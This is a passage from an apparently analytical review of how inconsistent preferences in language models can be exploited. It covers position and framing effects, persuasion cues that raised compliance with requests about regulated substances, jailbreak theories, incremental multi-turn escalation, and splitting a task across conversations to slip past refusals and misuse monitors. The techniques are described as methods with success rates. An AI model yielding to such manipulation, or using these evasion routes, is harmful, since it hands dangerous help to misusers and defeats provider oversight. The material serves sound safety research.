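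Training can also reduce the position effect. When Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model towards a chosen attitude to risk, adding terms that penalised sensitivity to position, its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. This fits Bales's weaker claim, since the inconsistency shrank when researchers worked to reduce it.

### Tests outside finance

Models also look fairly coherent in broader surveys of their preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models violate transitivity less often and a single utility function predicts their choices more accurately. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, compared outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest on average, and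 never less than 88.9%. However, the preferences a model expresses in a survey may not guide what it does.

Results on moral choices are more mixed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations fell into seven categories, such as disloyalty and emotional harm. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation produced 60 sets of choices. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer on every pair. Only eight sets (13%) passed a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the probability to follow the ranking. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

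The 60% is far lower than the transitivity scores for portfolios, partly because the two tests count failures differently. Buchanan and Foster scored one chain of three at a time, while here a single cycle anywhere among the seven categories failed a whole set. Seven categories make 35 groups of three. If only 1.5% of the groups contained a cycle, independently of one another, about 40% of the sets would fail. Groups that share a pair tend to fail together, so the true rate was probably higher than 1.5%, but the gap in consistency between financial and moral choices is still smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

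The order effects are harder to explain away. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two violations, the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, changed in 26 of 30 cases. Many of these changes may have been small, since moving one category by one place would count, but some were larger. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in the original order and second least serious in the reverse order. People show similar reversals in moral choices, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge, but an AI system answers the same question for thousands of strangers, each of whom can rearrange it.

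Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, as in Goldstein's example. Only 22% of the sets passed, so in most cases the probabilities were already inconsistent before the model had to settle on one answer. Yet when they averaged each model's responses across all twelve sets, four of the five models passed, with nearly the same moral ranking. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. This is a reason for caution about other coherence scores based on averages, including those for portfolios.

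These models, too, answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate before answering.

### Random and systematic errors

The position effect is systematic, because the same order of options pushes the answer the same way each time. Other inconsistencies are random, and an adversary has to use them differently. Hägele and colleagues found that greater capability does not reliably remove the random part. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The random share of those errors fell with model size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose noisily. When a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on a given question, a larger share of its error was random, while its accuracy was about the same.

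Imagine two assistants that check invoices in batches of five. Each approves a forged invoice 20% of the time on average. The first makes random mistakes, while the second always approves the first invoice in the batch and makes no other mistakes. A forger wants to get one invoice through.

| Situation | Random mistakes | Always approves the first invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The forged invoice is in a random place | 20% | 20% |
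| The forger puts it first | 20% | 100% |
| He puts it first, and the majority of five readings decides | 6% | 100% |
| The same, but the company shuffles the batch before each reading | 6% | 6% |

Suppose one assistant approves a forged invoice one time in five at random, and a second approves it whenever it appears in a particular place. An ordinary accuracy test would rate them equally because it would put the forged invoice in a random place. A forger would much prefer the second assistant. With the first, he expects four rejections for every approval, and any rejection could raise an alarm. A scheme that needed five approvals in a row would work about once in 3,000 attempts with the first assistant and every time with the second. He could also find the second assistant's fault using his own account, then exploit it against any company that runs the same model.

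Random and systematic faults also need different defences. Taking a majority of several readings reduces random mistakes, as long as the assistant is right more often than not, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers lowered the random share of error. It doesn't help with a fault that repeats in every reading. Shuffling the batch turns that systematic fault into a random one, which the majority vote can then reduce. Buchanan and Foster's averaging over two orders relies on the same idea. But the company has to know that order is the irrelevant feature and be able to vary it. A developer can try both orders of two options, but a request in ordinary language can take an enormous number of forms, and the developer doesn't know in advance which of them the model will treat differently.

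## Reframed requests and jailbreaks

A developer can't simply train a model to answer every wording of a request the same way, because the wording can carry relevant information. For example, someone who asks for a stranger's address might reveal a grudge. A changed answer is inconsistent only if the new wording gave the model no good reason to change it.

### When a changed answer is a fault

Decision theorists use the term extensionality for the rule that describing a decision in a different but equivalent way should not change the choice. *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality* treats framing effects as breaches of this rule but defends some of them, because a speaker's choice of description can convey something relevant. A builder who calls a house "60% finished" and one who calls it "40% unfinished" state the same fact, but a client might reasonably guess that the second builder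 is worried.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, give the exact condition. Two descriptions are information equivalent when nobody can infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one instead of the other. They argue that a framing effect counts against the chooser only if the descriptions are equivalent in this sense. For two wordings *d*₁ and *d*₂ of one request, framing dependence then means:

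Pr(*s* | *d*₁) = Pr(*s* | *d*₂) for every relevant state *s*, but Pr(comply | *d*₁) ≠ Pr(comply | *d*₂)

The states *s* include anything that affects the value of answering, such as who is asking, what they will do with the answer and where else they could find it.

The definition doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. A system that believed polite people are never dangerous would treat polite wording as strong evidence that a request is safe, and the axioms of expected utility allow such unreasonable beliefs. To judge a real system, we should use the probabilities that a well-informed observer would assign, given who actually sends such messages.

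People don't hold firmly to the rule. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that arguments for or against the rule do little to change their views. These opinions don't settle whether the responses are right, but language models learn from people's writing and ratings, so it would be surprising if models followed the rule more strictly than people do without special training.

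Suppose someone asks how to open a safe without its code and mentions being a locksmith. If true, this is a reason to answer, since locksmiths open safes for their owners. Being a dentist has almost no bearing on the request, so a system that helps dentists but not accountants shows framing dependence. If a thief claims to be a locksmith and the system believes him, it has responded coherently to false evidence. The thief has misused the system, but more consistent preferences would not have stopped him.

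An example shows when a system should act on such a claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the safe and 100 of them are thieves. If 30% of the honest people and 10% of the thieves say they are locksmiths, 280 people make the claim, and 10 of them (3.6%) are thieves. Among the 720 who don't make it, 90 (12.5%) are thieves. If the system counts helping a thief as 12 times as bad as helping an honest person is good, it should answer when the chance of a thief is below 1 in 13, or 7.7%. It therefore helps the self-described locksmiths and refuses everyone else, which is coherent.

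Suppose the thieves find out, and 90% of them start claiming to be locksmiths. The claim now comes from 270 honest people and 90 thieves, so the chance that someone making it is a thief is 25%, and the system should refuse. The plain request would now be the safer one, until thieves switched back to it. A system that carries on as before has an outdated belief about its users, but it is still not incoherent. Language models are prone to this error because they usually see one conversation at a time and can't tell that a claim has suddenly become more common.

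### Persuasion in a single message

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured how much social cues affect whether a model complies with requests it should refuse. They tested three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances. The cues came from seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people.

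For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000. Because newer models often hedge, they graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance that left out key details, or full compliance. A language model did the grading, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that the human check covered 70 conversations.

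Compliance rose from 35.3% in the controls to 51.3% with the cues. Dolan describes these figures as including partial compliance, so they don't measure how many more people would have received usable instructions. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

Six of the principles work within a single message:

| Principle | What the cue appeals to | Control | With the cue | Rise in points |
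|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The standing of an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | What other people commonly do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The seventh principle, commitment, had the largest effect, but it requires an earlier request in the same conversation. The other six, applied in a single message, raised average compliance from about 34% to 46%.

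We can't treat the 35.3% as a typical compliance rate for harmful requests, because Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot and kept only substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This made an effect easier to detect, but it also filled the experiment largely with close decisions. The order of two investment portfolios also had the most influence when the decision was close. The same cues might have little effect on a request that a model always refuses.

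The control prompts were about the same six substances but left out the persuasion cues. Even so, compliance ranged from 19% in the controls for liking to 57% in those for social proof, a 38-point gap that is larger than any of the six rises in the table. The controls differed from one another in many ways because each had to match the setting and format of its own cue. Some of those differences may have carried information, but the size of the gap suggests that a model's answer can depend heavily on features that weren't designed to persuade.

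An adversary could exploit this variation. Compliance averages about 40% across the twelve versions in the table, but someone who knew the results would choose the version with 76%. The effect can be even larger for a single model and substance than in these averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that one unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance.

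All three models reasoned before answering, so reasoning did not remove the effect. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning reduced it, because no condition had reasoning switched off. *Call Me A Jerk*, a preliminary study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), found a much larger effect in GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason first. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from about 33% to 72%. But some of those requests only asked the model to insult the user, which is much less serious. The smaller rise in 2026 could therefore reflect reasoning, better safety training or a more dangerous request.

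The most effective cues also differed between the two studies. In the 2025 results for insults, scarcity raised compliance from 13% to 85%, while in 2026 it added only 9 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, since a principle's effect depends heavily on how a researcher turns it into a prompt.

### Which cues could count as evidence

The matched controls separate the effect of a cue from the effects of message length and tone, but the two versions still contain different information. Some of the rise might be a sensible response to the information in the cue.

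Of the persuasion techniques, social proof is the most plausible as evidence. If thousands of students learn a procedure in ordinary courses, a model that explains it gives a criminal little that he couldn't get elsewhere. But a model often already has information about what is widely taught, so the user's assurance should matter only where that information is inconclusive. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control prompt already mentions how common the subject is, so the social proof cue adds little. That addition seems too small to justify a large change in the answer.

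Authority is weaker. Experts are more likely than other people to have a legitimate use for technical information, but anyone can claim expertise, and the thieves in the earlier example show how quickly such a claim loses its value. If the expert is a fictional character, the claim has no bearing on the real user.

A deadline can make a quick answer more valuable, for instance to a doctor in an emergency, but it doesn't make the requester's purpose more likely to be good, since criminals are often in a hurry too. Praise and favours have almost nothing to do with the harm an answer might cause. A system could value returning favours for their own sake without violating any axiom, but its developer would have given it a value that strangers can easily exploit.

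Being swayed by unity, such as a claim of kinship, is the hardest to defend. A person can reasonably trust a sister more than a stranger because they have known her for years. A language model has no relatives and no such history, so a claim of kinship gives it no extra knowledge of the user's intentions.

Liking, reciprocity and unity, the three cues that least plausibly count as evidence, raised compliance by an average of 12 points, about the same as the average for all six cues. The effect therefore can't be explained away as the models responding to information.

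Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user mentions a survey of people who said it should, while a survey of AIs has no effect. If a model were working out what assistants normally agree to do, a survey of AIs should be at least as informative as a survey of people. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but that the most plausible explanation is that models have absorbed patterns from human writing, in which people defer to experts and favour members of their own group. They think human raters then reinforced these patterns by rewarding cooperative replies.

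The models did resist some attempts. They sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, and Meincke and Shapiro said that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic. A coherent agent should respond this way, because an attempt at manipulation is evidence of a bad purpose. This resistance also means that an adversary has to find cues that influence the model without being detected, which makes premise 2 of the argument, that adversaries can find and use the irrelevant features, somewhat harder to satisfy.

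### Conflicts between values

*Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (Millière, 2025) gives a more general explanation of why rewording works. Developers usually train assistants to follow three norms: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These norms conflict when the system can't do everything they require. A complete answer to a dangerous question, for example, would be helpful and honest but not harmless. An attacker can word a request so that refusing seems to have bad consequences, or so that the possible harm seems irrelevant.

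Millière argues that models handle these conflicts badly because of how developers train them. People compare several replies to a prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. He calls the result shallow alignment, in which the model has dispositions to respond to particular kinds of prompt but no procedure for deciding between two dispositions when both apply, so it follows whichever one the wording triggers more strongly.

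Millière contrasts this with how people deliberate. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes across a serious accident on the way can work out that the duty to help outweighs the duty to keep the promise. He acknowledges that people don't always deliberate, and that con artists succeed by rushing their victims or putting them under stress. But he thinks people resist such manipulation far better than language models do, because they can stop and weigh the considerations. This is plausible for the cruder attacks he describes, but he doesn't compare people and models on the same requests.

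Millière disputes the idea that models simply fail to notice an obvious trick. He argues that many successful attacks tell a plausible story, and that the conflict would be real even if the story were true. For example, a student preparing for a debate might sincerely want arguments for a hateful position, and a model would still have to choose between helping the student and avoiding hateful content. He also points out that models can usually identify an absurd story when someone asks them directly whether it is plausible.

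That second reply is less convincing. A model may be able to recognise a trick when asked about it, yet fail to do so while answering a request. That mistake would not necessarily be a failure to weigh one value against another.

Training a model to reason doesn't automatically solve the problem. Millière gives examples in which DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mentioned safety concerns in its reasoning and then complied anyway. A more systematic study, Liu, Xu and colleagues' *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026), found that adding moral dilemmas or conflicts between values to harmful requests raised attack success rates in three reasoning models. Millière is more hopeful about training models to reason specifically about written safety rules, as OpenAI did with o1, but he notes that 28% of the attacks on one benchmark still succeeded against that model.

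Having several values that can conflict is not incoherent in itself. Suppose a model scores each possible answer as:

score = help to the user − *k* × expected harm

It answers if the score is positive. The trade-off *k* is the number of units of help needed to make up for one unit of harm. For example, suppose *k* is 8 and an answer would provide 5 units of help and cause 1 unit of expected harm.

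| What the wording changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain request) | 5 − 8 × 1 = −3 | Refuses |
| Gives good evidence that harm is half as likely | 5 − 8 × 0.5 = 1 | Answers |
| Leaves the expected harm alone but lowers *k* to 3 | 5 − 3 × 1 = 2 | Answers |

If *k* stays at 8 and the model changes its answer because the expected harm is lower, the model is still coherent. If the new wording lowers *k* instead, the model gives the same harm less weight because the request was described differently. An observer who sees only that the model first refused and then answered can't tell which happened.

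Some philosophers think that preferences can be rational even if they change with how an outcome is described. Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally prefer A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that he confuses preferences about an outcome with preferences about aspects of it. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, similarly treats these preferences as ones that hold other things being equal.

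Their distinction fits assistants well. Other things being equal, a model can prefer helpful answers to unhelpful ones and harmless answers to harmful ones, even though some answers are both helpful and harmful. These preferences become inconsistent only when the model has to rank whole answers and its ranking changes with the wording of the request.

Lau also suggests treating the description as part of what the person is choosing, so that one outcome described in two ways counts as two options. This would preserve extensionality in the same way that Grace's creature, which values balls differently on Tuesdays, satisfies the axioms, but a model would be just as easy to misuse.

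### Gaps in training as a rival explanation

Jailbreaks may have a simpler cause. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, which is close to Millière's explanation. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can set the first two aims against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it can understand and answer some requests in forms its safety training didn't cover.

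Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each idea and tested them on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested. When they altered the part of a prompt meant to create a conflict, the models stopped giving harmful answers, which suggests that the conflict caused those failures. The success of the other attacks suggests that gaps in training were also a weakness. These models are now old, so the figures are no guide to current ones, but researchers still use the two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis and adds that the specific reasons for these failures are still not well enough understood.

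If a jailbreak works because of a gap in training, calling the model's preferences inconsistent describes the failure without explaining it. Suppose an employer teaches a new receptionist to check the badge of everyone who enters by the front door, and she then lets in a stranger who comes up from the car park. Her behaviour is inconsistent, but not because she weighed security differently in the two cases. Nobody told her to check people coming from the car park, and telling her would fix the problem.

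This affects premise 4, that a coherent system with the same benign aims would resist misuse better. Filling the gap would make a model both safer and more consistent, but the added consistency would not be the reason it was safer.

The rival explanations overlap. Millière says that safety training generalises only to prompts similar to those it included, which is a claim about coverage. His view differs in also claiming that developers can't solve the problem by adding examples, because attackers will keep inventing conflicts that the examples don't include. He thinks only an ability to weigh norms in new situations would help.

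*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of poor coverage, since safety training on some categories of prompt failed to protect a model against others. But the model also became more vulnerable to most of the untrained categories. Poor coverage doesn't explain that increase, because a gap in training would only leave the model no better at handling those prompts than before.

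### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results for requests in an unfamiliar form that involve no special conflict, and for conflicts in a familiar form.

| Request | If gaps in training are the cause | If conflicts between values are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, no added conflict | Refuses | Refuses |
| Unfamiliar form, no added conflict | Often complies | Refuses |
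| Familiar form, added conflict | Refuses | Often complies |
| Unfamiliar form, added conflict | Often complies | Often complies |

The persuasion experiment comes closest to the third row. Its cues were social and its prompts were in English, so unfamiliar language is unlikely to explain the results. But the results could still reflect a gap in safety training, which may never have paired those cues with those requests. Almost any successful attack is unfamiliar in some respect, and only the developers know what their training data contained. A developer could check this explanation by training a model on many refusals involving a particular conflict, then testing it with stronger appeals to helpfulness in the same form. If compliance rose with the strength of the appeal, a gap in training would be a poor explanation.

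A researcher could also ask the model how harmful an answer would be under each wording. If the model gives a lower estimate for the wording it complies with, that wording either hid the harm or gave the model evidence, true or false, that there was less harm. If the estimates are the same, the model probably weighed harm differently against other considerations, or its judgement of harm did not influence its answer.

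Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) looked for a similar difference inside models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over 300 harmful prompts and over 300 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. They measured this at the end of the user's request. They found a second direction, associated with refusal, by using the same method just before the reply.

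In a small Llama model, an attack that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. This fits a conflict between values, since the model registered the harm and complied anyway. An attack that reworded the request lowered the harm signal, which looks more like a failure to recognise the harm. An attack that disguised the request as computer code lowered both signals. Jailbreaks therefore seem to have different causes, and neither explanation accounts for all of them.

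The signals predict behaviour imperfectly. The reworded requests raised the refusal signal, yet the model still complied. Even when the harm signal had been weak beforehand, it returned while the model was writing its reply. Chua and colleagues infer that the model detects harmful content as it writes it but doesn't then refuse. That would not be a failure to recognise harm, nor would it obviously be a deliberate choice to give harm less weight.

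They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, both before and during the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in the Llama model and 4.75 in a small Qwen model. This suggests that a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing contributes to jailbreaks, but the training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which may explain some of the drop. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites other work showing that computations for safety and for continuing the text compete in identifiable parts of a model.

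OpenAI tested a change in what safety training rewards in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). The paper describes two requests for the same technical information, one of which sounded slightly more malicious. OpenAI's o3 model refused that one and answered the other in full. The wording may have been weak evidence of intent, but anyone with a bad purpose could choose the more innocent version.

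Their alternative concentrates on the safety of the answer. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*), and multiplies the two:

reward = *h* × *s*

With invented numbers, a complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model does best by giving the safe explanation, whether or not the user sounds innocent. Intent still matters, because OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information it would otherwise allow if a user states a clear wish to cause harm. But hiding that wish should no longer get the user a dangerous answer.

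Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained on when to refuse with a version trained on the combined reward. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The combined-reward version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On a separate sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse.

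Both versions had the same amount of safety training, so a shortage of it can't explain the difference. Part of the problem seems to be that refusal training teaches a model to react to how malicious a request sounds rather than to what the answer would let someone do. But the prompts came from ordinary users and were not matched rewordings of the same request, so they can't show whether the new reward reduces framing dependence. A test of that would give both versions the same requests in several wordings that carry the same information, then compare how much each version's answers vary.

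## Staged sequences of requests

A user can also influence a model through the order of several undisguised requests, starting with something the model readily provides and asking for a little more each time. This resembles a money pump, because the agent finds every step acceptable but not the final result. In both cases, the agent compares each step only with its current position, not with where it began. The coffee drinker who can't taste the loss of one lump of sugar could be led the same way from three lumps to one, which she likes less.

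Unlike a money pump, a staged sequence doesn't return the agent to its starting point. An agent could stop either one early if it foresaw the whole sequence or kept to a plan fixed in advance, but a model rarely knows what a user will ask next.

### Six steps to level 6

Suppose a harmful task requires six pieces of information, and each piece the system supplies raises the harm someone could do by one level. The system refuses any request at level 5 or above that opens a conversation, but later in a conversation it accepts any request that goes only one level beyond what it has already supplied.

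The system would refuse if first asked for all six pieces at once. But if the user asks for one piece at a time, it supplies them all and reaches level 6 in six steps. A user who knew the rule could do it in three steps, by asking for four pieces at once, then the fifth, then the sixth. A longer task would take the system past level 6, because the rule has no upper limit.

A rule on the total would prevent this. Under such a rule, the system refuses any request that would bring everything supplied so far to level 5 or above, so it stops at level 4 however the user arranges the requests. The system only has to keep track of what it has already supplied, not predict what the user will ask next.

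That changes if the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation. The rule on the total then applies to each level 1 request separately and allows all six.

| How the user asks | One step beyond what it has given | Rule on the total |
|---|---|---|
| All six pieces at once | Refuses | Refuses |
| One at a time in one conversation | Reaches level 6 | Stops at level 4 |
| One at a time in six conversations | Reaches level 6 | Reaches level 6 |

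An outsider could get past the limit by using two conversations, with four pieces in one and two in the other. The rule on the total is coherent and has the right limit, but the system can't detect that the limit has been passed. The cause is missing information, as it is when a trader hides what is coming, so making the system more coherent would not help.

Developers can write an instruction similar to the rule on the total. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on adversarial multi-turn conversations, includes one that directs a model to consider what the user wants from all the turns combined. Under this instruction, the model should decline if the conversation is heading towards a harmful goal, even through innocent-seeming steps, but should not refuse just because a topic is sensitive. This is harder than adding up levels because the model has to work out what someone could do with the pieces together.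 The instruction also covers only the conversation the model can see.

### Splitting a task among conversations

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured how much splitting a task helps an attacker. It used 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent each part separately to a stronger model, and combined the replies.

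When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, because it nearly always refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers trained the weak model to split them better. The best of four other jailbreaks reached only 18.7%. Part of the rise from splitting would have occurred even if GPT-5's replies had been useless, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and a guess is sometimes right. But the weak model scored close to random guessing by itself, and the improved method scored 74% with GPT-4o, so the replies clearly helped.

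Splitting a request helps by avoiding refusals. On questions that the stronger model would answer anyway, splitting gave worse results than asking directly.

The parts are also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues tested a safety classifier on prompts derived from splitting up refused questions and questions that models normally answer. Given one of each, it would rate the prompt from the refused question as more suspicious about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on similar examples raised this to 76%. A larger classifier reached 71% on single prompts and 86% when it reviewed up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts together.

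That improvement came from giving the monitor more information, and it depends on the provider being able to link conversations to one person. False alarms rose considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small share of a user's traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a harder case, where someone spreads the parts over time and among different tools and AI agents, so that none of them has the broader context. Such a task may still leave signs before it is complete, because an agent working through it often causes smaller harms first, such as accessing someone's credentials.

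### When an earlier answer leads to another

Psychologists call one kind of staged request the foot-in-the-door technique. A person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one, an effect Freedman and Fraser described in 1966. The commitment test in Meincke and colleagues' persuasion experiment has the same structure. The user first made an easier, related request and, after getting an answer, asked for help with the regulated substance. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%.

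The effect differed between the three models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% in Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. If the three models averaged 47% without the earlier request, Haiku must already have complied about 82% of the time, so its rate had little room to rise.

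In the example Meincke and colleagues publish, the control conversation contains only the target request. The 36 points could therefore include the effect of any earlier exchange, as well as the effect of having answered a similar request.

Extra turns alone don't seem to make models much more likely to break rules. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested whether six models would follow custom rules of behaviour. GPT-4o broke them in 0.2% of cases in a single turn, 0.1% in simple conversations of several turns, and 25.1% when another program planned the conversation to make it fail. Four of the other five models also showed almost no increase in simple conversations. In the planned conversations, a case counted as a failure if any of five strategies worked. If the strategies were independent and equally effective, each would have succeeded in about 5.6% of cases, still far above the single-turn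 rate of 0.2%.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) similarly found that three assistants gave much more harmful help when a simulated user spread an aim over several turns than when the user stated it all at once. Commitment could explain this result, but a model might also fail to recognise the overall aim when it is spread across turns.

### What happens after a refusal

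The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. Someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request. The effect is usually much weaker. Jordan cites a review that found an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise 16.7% to only about 23%. The same person normally has to make both requests without delay, and an excessive opening request can make people less willing to help. Psychologists still disagree about whether the technique works through guilt, contrast, a sense of social responsibility or a wish to return a concession.

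Jordan tested the technique on nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The 60 items each asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. The larger version asked the model to rank every member of the class, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received each smaller request ten times under each of four conditions:

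- cold, with nothing before it;
- after a warm-up, a neutral factual question about the same class of institutions, which the model answered;
- after an unrelated refusal, in which the model turned down the larger version of a different item;
- after a related refusal, in which it turned down the larger version of the same item.

Two models from other companies judged every reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both classified it that way. The table gives the percentage of smaller requests that each tested model answered.

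| Model | Cold | After a warm-up | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
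| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The unrelated refusals come from a second run, in which the cold rates were within about two points of those shown.

Refusing a related request first raised compliance in four Anthropic models, with the largest increase in Opus 5, from 29.3% to 65.8%. It lowered compliance by 15.5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.0 in Haiku 4.5 and 23.0 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance. The technique would help an adversary with Opus 5 but backfire with Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two models answered nearly the same share of cold requests.

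The controls show that the gain depends on what the earlier turn contains. The warm-up lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. An unrelated refusal raised it in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, made no clear difference in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered it in the other five. Compliance was higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one in every model, though in Gemini 3.1 Pro the gap was only 0.7 points and could be due to chance.

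Opus 5's figures are harder to interpret because it didn't always refuse the larger request. Both judges scored its reply as a full refusal in only 57.5% of cases, and some of the other replies already gave much of the ranking. It answered the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and at least 97% of the time after any other reply. Part of its gain may therefore be closer to a foot-in-the-door effect, in which one concession leads to another. But when Jordan compared only the full refusals with cold requests for the same items, a gain of 27 to 34 points remained, depending on the weighting.

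### Why the gain did not carry over to ordinary refusals

Jordan also tried the technique on six models with requests from public refusal benchmarks, using requests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This gave 399 pairs of model and request. No model showed a statistically significant increase in compliance. Compliance fell by 13.3 points in Opus 5, but with only 30 requests this could be chance.

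The difference seems to depend on what the user wants. Most of the refused requests in the public collections asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, while the 60 items asked only for an opinion. Jordan had 265 requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. On a separate set of requests, a related refusal raised compliance by 20.5 points when the user wanted an explanation or opinion and lowered it by 11.7 points when the user wanted something usable. Each request ran only once per condition, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

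Jordan suggests that the scope of the model's refusal matters. A model that declines to rank every airline because it would be guessing can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write a set of instructions because they would be harmful, the same objection applies to writing half of them.

This limits what we can learn from the study about misuse. Naming a complacent advertising agency may be unfair to the agency, but it doesn't help anyone commit a serious crime. Meincke and colleagues asked for help making regulated substances, which could. They also counted partial answers as compliance, while Jordan didn't, so the percentages in the two studies aren't comparable. Jordan's largest gains came on requests where compliance does little harm, and nothing in the results suggests that retreating from a refused request elicits dangerous instructions.

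### Two earlier answers with opposite effects

An earlier answer raised compliance in Meincke and colleagues' commitment test but lowered it in Jordan's warm-up condition. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because Jordan's nine models included all three from the commitment test.

| Model | Change after answering an easier, related request | Change after answering a neutral warm-up question |
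|---|---|---|
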